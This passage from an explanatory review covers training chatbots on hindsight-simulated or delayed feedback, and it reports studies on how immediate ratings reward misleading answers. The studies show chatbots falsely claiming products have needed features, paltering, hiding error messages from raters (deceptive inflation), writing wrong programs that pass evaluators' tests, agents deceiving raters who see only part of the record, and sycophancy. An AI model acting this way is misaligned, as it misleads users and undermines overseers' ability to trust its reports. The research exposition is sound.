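| Grok-4.7 (xAI), September 2026 | 13.8% |

xAI's models went from the worst result to the best in 19 months, so a high rate of these faults is avoidable. Across all 26 models, flattery was still one of the most common faults, appearing in 54% of the checks for it. Everyday rates are probably much lower, because Huang and colleagues chose messages that had already led older models to misbehave. The overall figures also cover more than sycophancy. Grok-4.7's most common fault was failing to make clear that it is an AI.

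Huang and colleagues published the opening messages in May 2026, so companies could have trained later models on them. To check for this, they kept back 229 longer conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was fine but a later one was not. Grok-4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the lowest failure rates on these too. But models failed more often in the longer conversations than on the opening messages, so a developer who tested only first replies would underestimate how often its model fails.

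## Does showing raters the consequences first solve the problem?

When a user rates advice before acting on it, the advice can affect how well she expects it to turn out. If a chatbot tells her that a cheap television has every feature she wants, she may rate the chatbot highly and regret the purchase a week later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), in which raters see a simulated outcome of the advice before they judge it. This gives developers a form of hindsight feedback without waiting for real events.

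### How advice can inflate its own rating

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways to value a conversation that has just ended. Both use EU(s, z), the user's expected benefit given the state of the world, s, and her state of mind, z. For someone shopping for a television, s includes each television's real features, and z includes what she now believes about those features, which determines what she buys.

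foresight value = average of EU(s, z), weighting each s by the probability the user gives it

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), weighting each s by the probability the simulator gives it

Suppose a shopper insists on 8K resolution, a very sharp picture, and none of the three televisions on offer has it. A suitable television at the best price would be worth +1 to her, an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The chatbot falsely says that one of them has 8K, and she becomes 90% sure of it. The foresight value of the conversation is then

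0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

After an honest answer she would buy nothing, which is worth 0, so immediate feedback favours the lie. A simulator with the correct product details gives −1 for the lie and 0 for the honest answer. If the chatbot lied more convincingly, the foresight value would rise towards 1, but the hindsight value would stay at −1.

Showing raters simulated consequences first works only if the simulator doesn't rely on what the chatbot said. When a language model simulates the outcome, Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of its prompt. They argue that even an inaccurate simulator then gives the chatbot no incentive to mislead anyone, because the chatbot's words don't affect the simulator's errors.

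That argument seems too strong, because errors can mislead training even if the chatbot didn't cause them. If the simulator gives the television a 40% chance of having 8K, the lie is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which is less than honesty, but at 60% the lie is worth +0.2, which is more. The chatbot can't make the simulator overrate a product, but it can learn to recommend products that the simulator already overrates.

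Raters asked to think further ahead would still be predicting the consequences of advice without having seen them. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), raters rank advice once by what the person would want now and once by what would help in the longer term. Both rankings are predictions, so persuasive advice could still influence them.

Liang and colleagues also calculate how much raters can miss if they see only the first part of what follows. If the consequences they see stop after N further steps, the missing ones can change the difference in value between two policies by at most

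γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 points when N is 0, about 3.1 when N is 10 and about 0.05 when N is 50. Longer hindsight therefore brings ratings closer to the full benefit. The calculation assumes that the simulated consequences are accurate, so the limit may not hold if the simulator is wrong.

### From advice to a simulated purchase

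Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. Every scenario offers three options, each with a price and eight features, such as a laptop's battery life or a restaurant's vegan dishes. The chatbot can see the features but the user can't, and in some versions the user can't see the prices either. Some features are unspecified, so the chatbot doesn't always know the answer to a question.

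In the shopping task, a simulated customer who needs a particular feature consults the chatbots of two stores that sell the same three products. After each conversation, she chooses a product or decides to buy nothing. With immediate feedback, she then picks the store that served her better. With hindsight simulation, she learns whether her purchase has the feature she needed before she picks a store. Her choices between stores become training data, either for a reward model used with PPO or directly for DPO.

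The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the customer, made her decisions, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings. The trained chatbots were Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

They measured the benefit to the customer with a score called true utility. It is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if her purchase lacks the feature she needs. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. If two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and the other scores 0.77.

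In all three tasks, training on immediate feedback raised ratings but lowered true utility, while hindsight simulation raised true utility. The table shows the results for the Llama 2 chatbot trained with PPO on the shopping task. Ratings run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by the 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
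| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A customer who ignored the chatbot and never bought anything would score 0. Immediate feedback therefore produced a chatbot much worse than no chatbot, and hindsight feedback produced one somewhat better than none. No chatbot could average 1, because in some scenarios no product has the required feature.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, shows what went wrong with immediate feedback. It measured how often a Llama 3 chatbot told shoppers that the cheapest product had the feature they wanted.

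| What the chatbot knew about the feature | Said it was present, before training | Said it was present, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. Training seems to have left its knowledge of the products largely intact but made its statements to customers depend less on that knowledge. Giving such a model better product information would probably not have made it honest.

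### What 200 shoppers thought

To test whether real people would react like the simulated customers, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 Americans online for a five-minute study. Each person shopped in one of ten scenarios with a Llama 3 chatbot trained on either immediate feedback or hindsight. They could ask about the feature they needed, ask about the price or make a decision. They then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product had the feature. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The regret rate is the share who returned it.

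| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

With about 100 people in each group, the difference of 0.05 in immediate ratings could easily be chance. A developer running the kind of A/B test OpenAI used for GPT-4o would have seen no reason to prefer either chatbot. The differences in the other three measures are large and statistically significant. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, people's first ratings had no clear relationship with how much they had benefited.

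The chatbots' replies were written in advance, so everyone who asked a chatbot the same question in the same scenario got the same answer. The study tested many people but only ten scenarios, and an unusually bad reply could have affected several people's results at once. This makes the usual significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence. Liang and colleagues report that the hindsight-trained chatbot did consistently better across scenarios, so one or two odd replies probably don't explain the result.

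Participants also weren't spending their own money, and they learned the outcome within minutes. Someone who waits a week for a television and then has to return it might be angrier with the chatbot, or might have forgotten what it said.

### Does the honesty carry over to other tasks?

Liang and colleagues also gave the shopping-trained Llama 3 models a set of tests called TrustLLM, with no further training.

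| TrustLLM test | Original model | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on hallucination tests (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Change in answers when the user's preference changes (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| Refusal to give out private details (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Private email addresses revealed (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

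Hindsight training did best in every row, which suggests that the model learned something more general than how to describe televisions. The improvement on sycophancy (second row) is small. The gain in accuracy comes mostly from question answering (0.41 to 0.52) and summarising (0.42 to 0.51), with little change on the other two hallucination tests. None of the tests measured whether people who took the model's advice were better off.

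### Was it hindsight or better information?

Raters in the hindsight condition gave their ratings after the purchase, and they also knew a fact about the product that the other raters didn't. Someone who saw the product details straight after the conversation could have caught the same lie before buying anything. Liang and colleagues didn't compare hindsight ratings with immediate ratings by people who had the product details, so their experiments can't show whether seeing the consequences mattered or only knowing those details.

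Developers need to know this because checking a fact usually takes less work than simulating an outcome. Delay alone would have left these shoppers believing the same false claim, although a 2024 workshop version of *RLHS* credits the improvement to the hindsight gained by "simply delaying human feedback".

Hindsight could help more than fact-checking when a chatbot misleads people without saying anything false, which is called paltering. *Machine Bullshit* gives the example of an adviser who says that a fund has historically had strong returns but leaves out its high risk. After training on immediate feedback, paltering was the most harmful of the four kinds of misleading language in the study. Replies that contained it were associated with a drop in true utility of 0.89, compared with 0.49 before training.

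A fact-checker would find no error in the sentence about the fund, but an investor who had seen a simulated loss might still rate the adviser badly. This is a good reason to try hindsight on such cases, though Liang and colleagues did not train any models on hindsight in that study.

### Outcomes that never come to light

Buyers in the main experiments learned only about the product they had bought, which Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight. In their example of how this can fail, a simulated customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks but can't see the prices. Two dishwashers qualify, at $770 and $950. A chatbot trained on partial hindsight tells her that only the $950 one has adjustable racks, and she buys it. Its racks do adjust, so even in hindsight she has no reason to complain, although she paid $180 more than she needed to.

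In the study of 200 shoppers, people who bought nothing received no new information, so if a chatbot had wrongly persuaded them that no product was suitable, they would never have found out. The same was true of the simulated travellers whom Williams and colleagues' chatbot talked out of their trips.

A simulator could show the customer what would have happened if she had bought the cheaper dishwasher, which waiting for real events can't do. But it would need the facts about the options she rejected. Liang and colleagues tried this kind of fuller information, which they call oracle hindsight, with the Llama 2 chatbot, and it closely aligned ratings with true utility.

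### Raters who see only part of the work

The same difficulty arises when an AI system does much of its work where raters can't see it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses raters who must infer what happened from incomplete evidence. In its main example, an assistant installs software on a user's computer and can add an instruction that hides any error messages.

Made-up numbers show why it might learn to do so. Suppose a failed installation with a visible error is worth −1 to the user, and a failure with the error hidden is worth −2 because it is harder to fix. Not trying to install the program is worth 0. If the rater sees no message about the program, she can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If she thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure, she values the silence at

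0.25 × (−2) + 0.75 × 0 = −0.5

The rater therefore prefers the hidden error to the visible one, even though the hidden one is worse. Training penalizes the assistant for hiding errors only if she thinks the chance is above 50%.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the assistant makes its work look better than it is. A rater who is too suspicious causes the opposite problem, which they call overjustification. If she assumes that silence means the assistant did nothing, it may learn to print long reports that she doesn't want. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting reporting last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step.

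They proved that if the policy RLHF ranks highest isn't truly the best one, it must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. It also covers DPO, so leaving out the reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

Developers could try to correct for what raters can't see. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated raters whose beliefs were known exactly, and built those beliefs into the training. This produced the best policy in three of the four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, though they attributed one of the three to luck. But sometimes the ratings don't contain enough information. If a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, developers can't learn from any number of ratings which setting the user would want.

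The problem now appears in language models that act on their own over many steps. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) reports that training such agents for task success, with raters who didn't see the whole history, raised the deception rate to nearly 100% on all three tasks. Changing the evaluation method brought the rate close to zero, and on two of the tasks the agents also completed more work without using forbidden tools.

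Hindsight solves the installation problem if the user tries to open the program and finds that it doesn't work. It wouldn't help if the assistant had silently skipped a backup, unless the simulated future included a disk failure. Developers therefore have to choose simulated events that would expose a fault, so they need some idea of what might be wrong.

### Raters who run out of time

Raters may also have all the evidence but too little time to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After RLHF, people approved of the models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the reading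 task, and the share of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

The models seem to have adapted to how people check programs. In a pilot study, people had tested programs with only two or three simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. After this training, the models' incorrect programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

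However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the training code for the reading task. The code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model didn't see the passage at all. Under these conditions, a model can learn to sound right but can't learn to answer correctly.

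Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems for one version of the reading task and switched to a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying flat. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance. Even then, they did not see the original pattern of reward rising as accuracy fell.

They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, for which the code had truncated about a third of the problems. Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic, since human raters often can't read everything either. The original evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. But the experiment is weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF would cause this, because the models had so little chance to learn the right answers. It also didn't vary the time limit, so it can't show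 how much extra time would have helped the evaluators.

Seeing consequences could make up for a shortage of time, because using something also tests it. Suppose a program fails on 1% of inputs. A rater who tries three inputs has a 3% chance of finding the fault:

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.03

After 300 uses, the chance is about 95%. Developers can simulate those uses by running the program, without knowing where the fault is. A language model that predicts whether the program will work without running it could miss the fault, just as the rater did.

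### How good does the simulator have to be?

When the chatbot's own model simulated the shopping outcomes, true utility was 0.12, only slightly below the 0.18 achieved with a model ten times larger. This offers limited reassurance, because these outcomes were about as easy to simulate as consequences can be. The simulator only had to predict whether a product met a stated requirement, and the outcome was known one step after the purchase.

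The woman who wants a week of dinners would be harder to simulate. The simulator would have to predict how long each recipe takes her, whether she enjoys it and whether she gives up on the plan by Wednesday. If the chatbot wrongly estimates that a recipe takes 20 minutes, a simulator built on the same model may make the same mistake, even if its prompt leaves out the conversation. The simulated week would then go well, and the rater would reward the bad plan with more confidence than without the simulation.

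Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for decisions with several stages. They add that people value the same outcome differently, and suggest adapting simulations to each user. They also expect the method to improve as models get better at predicting outcomes. That is plausible for errors caused by ignorance, but better prediction wouldn't necessarily reveal what a particular user wants.

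The simulated customer can also be wrong. Liang and colleagues checked theirs against people in ten shopping scenarios, with 30 people judging each. It preferred the same store as the majority in all ten, and its decisions matched people's 95% of the time. That is far better than AI judges did on the InterMT dataset. But ten matches out of ten would happen about 5% of the time even if the true rate of agreement with the majority were only 74%. Choosing a store is also easy when one chatbot has plainly lied.

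*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) warns that a description of a user can look reasonable but leave out details needed to reproduce their behaviour. It proposes simulating a real conversation, comparing the simulation with the original, and revising the description where the simulated user acted differently. This could make simulated customers more realistic, but it needs records of how real users behaved.

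Another option is to replay real events instead of inventing them. *ReLiveGym* (2026) takes agents through weeks of past events and, after each replayed day, gives them a record of their earlier commitments and what happened. This works well for forecasts, because the weather or an election result doesn't depend on what the agent said about it. It works less well for advice, because a record of what one user did can't show what would have happened if she had followed another suggestion. For consequences that developers can neither simulate nor replay, *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes following real users and asking for their judgements later.

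## Could training use judgements made days or weeks later?

Simulating whether a woman will enjoy a week of dinners is hard, but developers could ask her when the week is over. Waiting for real consequences takes time, and many users will never answer. Delayed feedback is worth collecting only if people's later judgements differ from their first ones in a way that helps developers tell good replies from bad ones.

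### Do people change their ratings within days?

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* describes BITE, a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation twice. If the conversation is about one of nine topics, such as shopping, travel or homework, the extension asks for ratings straight away. It then checks the emails the user opens in Gmail. When one is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation, the extension shows the conversation again and asks for new ratings. Someone who planned a trip with ChatGPT might get the second request when she opens an email from a hotel confirming her booking.

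Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, mostly about homework, and 71 of them received both sets of ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | Above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | Above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

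Most changes were for the worse, but only the change in trust was statistically significant. The p-value for clarity was 0.068, even though all 29 changes went the same way. If those changes were independent, the odds of that happening by chance would be about one in 270 million. But each person rated many conversations, and someone who becomes more critical may lower all of her ratings. The clarity result may reflect only four participants, because the usual version of the researchers' test gives 0.068 when four people's averages all move in the same direction. The result for trust is also weak, because five independent tests have a 23% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck.

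A matching email is also a poor substitute for an outcome, since a hotel confirmation shows that someone booked a room but not whether she enjoyed her stay. Participants gave second ratings only when there was a matching email, so the study can't separate the effect of consequences from the effects of time or of being asked twice. One participant said the repeated questions made her notice how often the chatbot affirmed her.

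The interviews help explain why people changed their minds. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described to her. She lowered her rating after a colleague told her that the policy no longer existed, which she could have looked up on the first day. Another participant cooked a chatbot's recipe and found that parts of it were confusing and that it made too little food, which she could hardly have learned without trying it.

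### What happens over several weeks?

Randomised trials have followed far more people for longer. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, gave 2,302 British adults a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, using one of eight versions of the chatbot. The versions differed in their safety instructions, how practical their suggestions were, and whether they had personal information about the user. A control group talked to the chatbot about hobbies.

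Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. Training on the scores from right after the conversation would therefore have steered the chatbot away from discussing people's problems because of a difference that soon disappeared.

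A later rating could also have misled the developer by suggesting that the advice worked. On a five-point scale of how much better the advice made them feel, people who had followed it gave ratings about one point higher at the follow-up than people who had not. The gap was just as large in the hobby group, so it may only reflect that people who follow advice are more motivated or more positive. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped or neither did.

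*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that is more informative about products people use every day. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager to build a relationship. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones. Every row except the last uses a scale from 0 to 100.

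| Measure | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | 11 points higher |
| How engaging, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| How helpful, whole month | No clear difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher, with the gap growing |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
| Emotional and social health after the month | No clear difference |

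Over time, people liked the warm versions less and the cold ones more. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, which developers typically train on, overestimate how much people will approve of a warm chatbot later. But people still rated the warm versions higher at the twentieth session, so training on those later ratings would also favour warmth, though less strongly. Training on how much people missed the chatbot would favour warmth more as the weeks passed. A month of warmth did not improve people's health, and neither signal would show this. For 23% of participants, sadness about the conversations ending grew while their enjoyment fell.

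Approval doesn't always fade. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) reports a three-week trial in which people felt increasingly understood by a sycophantic chatbot, yet were less satisfied with their real social lives than people who used a neutral one. Familiarity can also change ratings. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Repeated use had a larger effect than personalisation on how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed. A developer who compared one model's ratings on day five with another's on day one could therefore mistake familiarity for quality.

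Some AI products do have lasting benefits. Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, tested an AI mental health app with 1,964 Mexican women who had mild to severe psychological distress. Over six months, access to the app improved their mental health by 0.3 standard deviations. The app and its users were very different from those in the British trials, so the results don't conflict. Together, they show that long-term outcomes can reveal a benefit or the lack of one.

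### Turning a later outcome into a training signal

Anderson and colleagues, who proposed the optional well-being mode, suggest several ways to train it. In their example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals, and each time the chatbot says the other person is probably just busy. No single reply is clearly wrong, but weeks of such replies can delay an honest look at the relationship.

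The cheapest option is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being. A good reply might help the user live with uncertainty, invite her to consider the other person's view, or support her without endorsing her interpretation. Raters can judge all of this immediately. Before relying on these scores, researchers check later outcomes to see whether people who receive such replies do better. Anderson and colleagues accept that much of this checking has not yet been done.

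A more expensive option is to train a model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. Developers could then reward each reply for how much it raises the predicted chance of a good outcome, as they do with steps in maths solutions. Suggesting that the user ask the person directly might raise the predicted chance that the user will see the situation clearly in a month, while more reassurance might lower it. Developers would still have to decide which outcome to aim for.

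The most resource-intensive option is to compare whole trajectories and prefer those that end in less regret or greater clarity, so developers don't have to work out which reply made the difference. Developers can continue the same conversation in two ways with simulated users, but a real user experiences only one version. If two users receive different dating advice and one ends up happier, the reason may be that the person she was dating was more interested in her, rather than that she got better advice.

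Random assignment solves this on average, but it takes many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly

16 / d² people in each group

Detecting an effect as large as the Mexican app's (0.3 standard deviations) takes about 180 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.05 takes 6,400. Measuring well-being beforehand reduces these numbers, but the study would still compare only two versions of a chatbot, whereas training has to distinguish between thousands of replies.

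Delayed outcomes are therefore better suited, for now, to testing finished models and checking cheaper signals than to scoring individual replies. Anderson and colleagues similarly suggest that developers first use voluntary follow-ups, days or weeks later, to evaluate models, and train on them only after researchers have validated them. The follow-ups could include established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and questions about the particular decision. The questions about the decision will probably reveal more, because one conversation rarely changes how satisfied someone is with their life.

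### Predicting the outcome from early signs

Medical researchers often face the same delay. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (2023) notes that trials of AIDS treatments show changes in the amount of virus in the blood well before they show changes in deaths. Researchers call an early measurement that stands in for a later result a surrogate. Technology companies use surrogates to judge product changes within days instead of months.

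One common method, the surrogate index, uses past data to learn how early signs relate to the final result. Suppose 80% of people who cooked the first two dinners in a chatbot's plan were happy with it at the end of the week, compared with 30% of everyone else. With the old chatbot, half of users cook the first two dinners. In a short test, a new chatbot raises this to 60%. The predicted shares of happy users are

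old: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%

new: 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%

After two days, the developer can estimate an improvement of five percentage points. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) gives three conditions for this to work. The test must assign users to the two chatbots at random, or by a method as good as random. The early signs must capture everything about the new chatbot that affects the final result. The link between the early signs and the final result must be the same for the new users as for the past ones.

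The second condition is easy to break. If the new chatbot gets more people to start by putting its best recipes first, the later dinners may disappoint them. Suppose only 65% of those who cook the first two dinners are now happy at the end. The true figure for the new chatbot is then

0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 30% = 51%

The early sign has improved but the final result has got worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes another way this can happen. Keen cooks are more likely to start the plan and to enjoy finishing it, so part of the gap between 80% and 30% reflects their enthusiasm. A chatbot that talks reluctant cooks into starting won't make them keen, so the prediction will be too optimistic.

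Researchers can check a surrogate by waiting for the real outcome and comparing the two. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) did this for a company choosing which customers to target, where the real outcome was revenue over 18 months. Choosing customers by their revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat what the company was already doing, but choosing them with a surrogate index did. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) compared the index's predictions with the results of 200 A/B tests at Netflix. The predictions identified enough of the changes that really worked that, under reasonable assumptions, running many short tests was better than running fewer long ones.

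The simplest surrogate is the short-run effect multiplied by a conversion factor, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls an autosurrogate. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm chatbots' lead in engagement shrank by 62%, which suggests a factor of 0.38. A first-session lead of 8 points would then predict a later lead of about 3. Multiplying every score by 0.38 wouldn't change which reply ranks first, so the correction helps only if different qualities get different factors. Ratings of helpfulness stayed stable over the month, so their factor would be about 1. If one reply leads by 8 points on engagement and another by 5 on helpfulness, and the developer adds the two scores, the first reply ranks higher on the day, but the second would lead by about 5 to 3 a month later.

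Training is a harder test of a surrogate than an A/B test is. A company like Netflix uses the prediction to choose among changes that its staff designed for reasons other than raising it. Training changes a chatbot's behaviour in whatever way raises the prediction, even if that breaks the link between the prediction and the real outcome, as moving the best recipes to the front does. A surrogate that worked for last year's models needs checking again after a new model has trained on it.

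### What recommender systems learned

Companies that recommend videos and posts have already tried to move beyond instant reactions. According to *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), early systems aimed for clicks, views and likes, until researchers and platforms recognised that these often diverge from users' longer-term interests. Many platforms then switched to "long-term value", but mostly measured it by whether people kept using the platform, which can make problems such as addiction worse. Denton and colleagues regard optimising for people's long-term well-being as still unsolved, and warn chatbot developers against using engagement or continued use as their only goal.

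A small trial shows why continued use is a poor measure of benefit. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or social health compared with the games. But four weeks later, the games had turned out to be more habit-forming. A developer who judged by return visits would have preferred the games, even though they did no more for people's social lives.

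Surveys are an alternative. Platforms ask some users what they thought of a particular item, then train a model to predict everyone else's answers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several platforms found at least one such model whose predictions correlated with long-term retention. Predictions based on other surveys did not, depending on the survey's wording and how the platform defined retention, and there was no clear public evidence on the question. Chatbot developers could do the same with a delay, by surveying a small sample of users a month later and predicting how the rest would answer. But if they chose survey questions by how well the answers predicted retention, they would again be rewarding return visits.

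Some platforms also ask users about their last session when they start the next one. This is an easy way to delay the question, but it misses people who were so unhappy that they never came back.

### Who would answer, and who would see the data?

Voluntary follow-ups can give biased results. Suppose 1,000 people take a chatbot's advice, and it works for 800 of them. If 5% of the satisfied users and 20% of the dissatisfied ones answer a follow-up, the developer receives 40 answers from each group and concludes that the advice fails half the time. Sending more requests wouldn't fix this, but paying a random sample to answer would, and the trials suggest that this is possible. About 95% of Luettgau and colleagues' participants returned after two to three weeks. Ordinary users who get a question from a company during a busy day will be much harder to reach.

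The answers are also hard to trace to particular replies. Denton and colleagues point out that people encounter AI alongside many other influences on their lives. Someone who regrets a career change may have been given good advice but ended up with a bad manager. Asking what she thinks of the advice, instead of how she is doing, reduces this problem but brings back the bias that Luettgau and colleagues revealed by using a control group.

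Privacy is a more serious obstacle. BITE has to read both the conversation and the user's email to time its questions well. Its designers limited the risk by keeping browsing history on the user's computer. At each follow-up, the extension asks permission to share only the relevant browsing from between the conversation and the email. Three of the eight participants wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses. A commercial developer could avoid reading emails by asking users to choose a date for the follow-up, but it would sometimes ask too early.

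Anderson and colleagues agree that follow-ups should be voluntary and collect as little as possible. They add that going without follow-ups has risks too, because companies already optimise for engagement, which can also affect people's lives in the long run without anyone checking. This is a fair reason to collect some outcomes, but the data would still be sensitive. Follow-ups about relationships would also contain information about partners and friends who never agreed to take part.

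### Who decides what is good for the user?

A chatbot trained on later outcomes will sometimes resist what a user wants now. If she asks for help with a resignation letter, the chatbot may predict that she will regret sending it and try to dissuade her. Anderson and colleagues respond to the charge of paternalism by saying that the mode is optional. They add that the chatbot should briefly explain any disagreement and let users overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people.

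Denton and colleagues add that ideas of a good life differ between people and cultures, and that something good for one person can harm others. They want developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values. Asking users to judge their own outcomes avoids some of this difficulty, because they apply their own standards. But developers still choose what to ask and when, and both can affect the answer. A user who resigns from her job may feel relieved after a week, foolish after three months without work, and grateful after two years in a better job.

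The longer developers wait for judgements, the more likely they are to have replaced the model. For example, Luettgau and colleagues' trial used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the results appeared in November 2025. Old judgements can still be useful, because developers can attach them to the text of the conversation and train a reward model that scores newer models' replies. This works best for replies that stand on their own. Ratings of clarifying questions are less useful because they also depend on how well the old model used the answers.

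### Is the later judgement the better one?

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was predictable all along, which is known as hindsight bias. They may blame a chatbot for failing to foresee what nobody could have foreseen. The BITE researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether participants' second ratings were more accurate or instead reflected this bias or changed expectations.

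Using a chatbot can also change the person who later judges it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a warm chatbot increased people's wish for AI companionship, while a single session had no clear effect a month later. If a user approves of such a chatbot after a year, we can't tell from her rating whether she has learned what is good for her or become attached to it.

Bad luck mostly averages out across users, as long as people weigh good and bad results equally. Suppose a chatbot suggests asking for a promotion, which has a 70% chance of going well (+1) and a 30% chance of going badly (−1). Users for whom it goes badly will rate the advice unfairly low, but its average rating is 0.4, which is correctly higher than that of a cautious suggestion that always brings +0.2.

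Loss aversion can reverse that result. If users feel a bad result 2.25 times as strongly as a good one, the average rating for the bolder advice is

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2.25 × 1 = 0.025

The cautious suggestion now scores higher, and a chatbot trained on these ratings will learn to discourage sensible risks. With the more recent estimate of 1.6, the bolder advice would still score slightly higher, at 0.22 against 0.2. Rating the advice immediately would avoid this distortion, because nobody has lost anything yet. Raters who wait are more like investors, who react to real losses one at a time.

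Asking about several decisions together could reduce the effect, as it did for people who bet in blocks, but the developer would then have to work out which pieces of advice had helped.

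## Can a short-sighted learner be safer if its raters look ahead?

In the dinner example, raising the discount factor helped the chatbot learn to ask about allergies. But a far-sighted learner also gets credit for opening replies that raise later ratings in ways the user wouldn't want. Suppose the chatbot can open by warning that most people hate their first week of home cooking. The user rates the warning 0, then rates a mediocre plan +3 because she expected worse. If the chatbot opens with something friendly instead, she rates the opening +0.5 and the same plan only +1. With a discount factor of 1, the ratings add up to 3 for the warning and 1.5 for the friendly opening, so training favours the warning. With a factor of 0, only the rating of the opening itself counts, so training favours the friendly one.

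Someone who read only the warning would have no reason to suspect a trick. Such cases are the best argument for keeping a learner short-sighted, because training then gives it no reward for setting up a later payoff, even if no rater can spot the set-up. But a useful question also earns no credit unless the rater can tell at the time that it will help.

### From approval-directed agents to MONA

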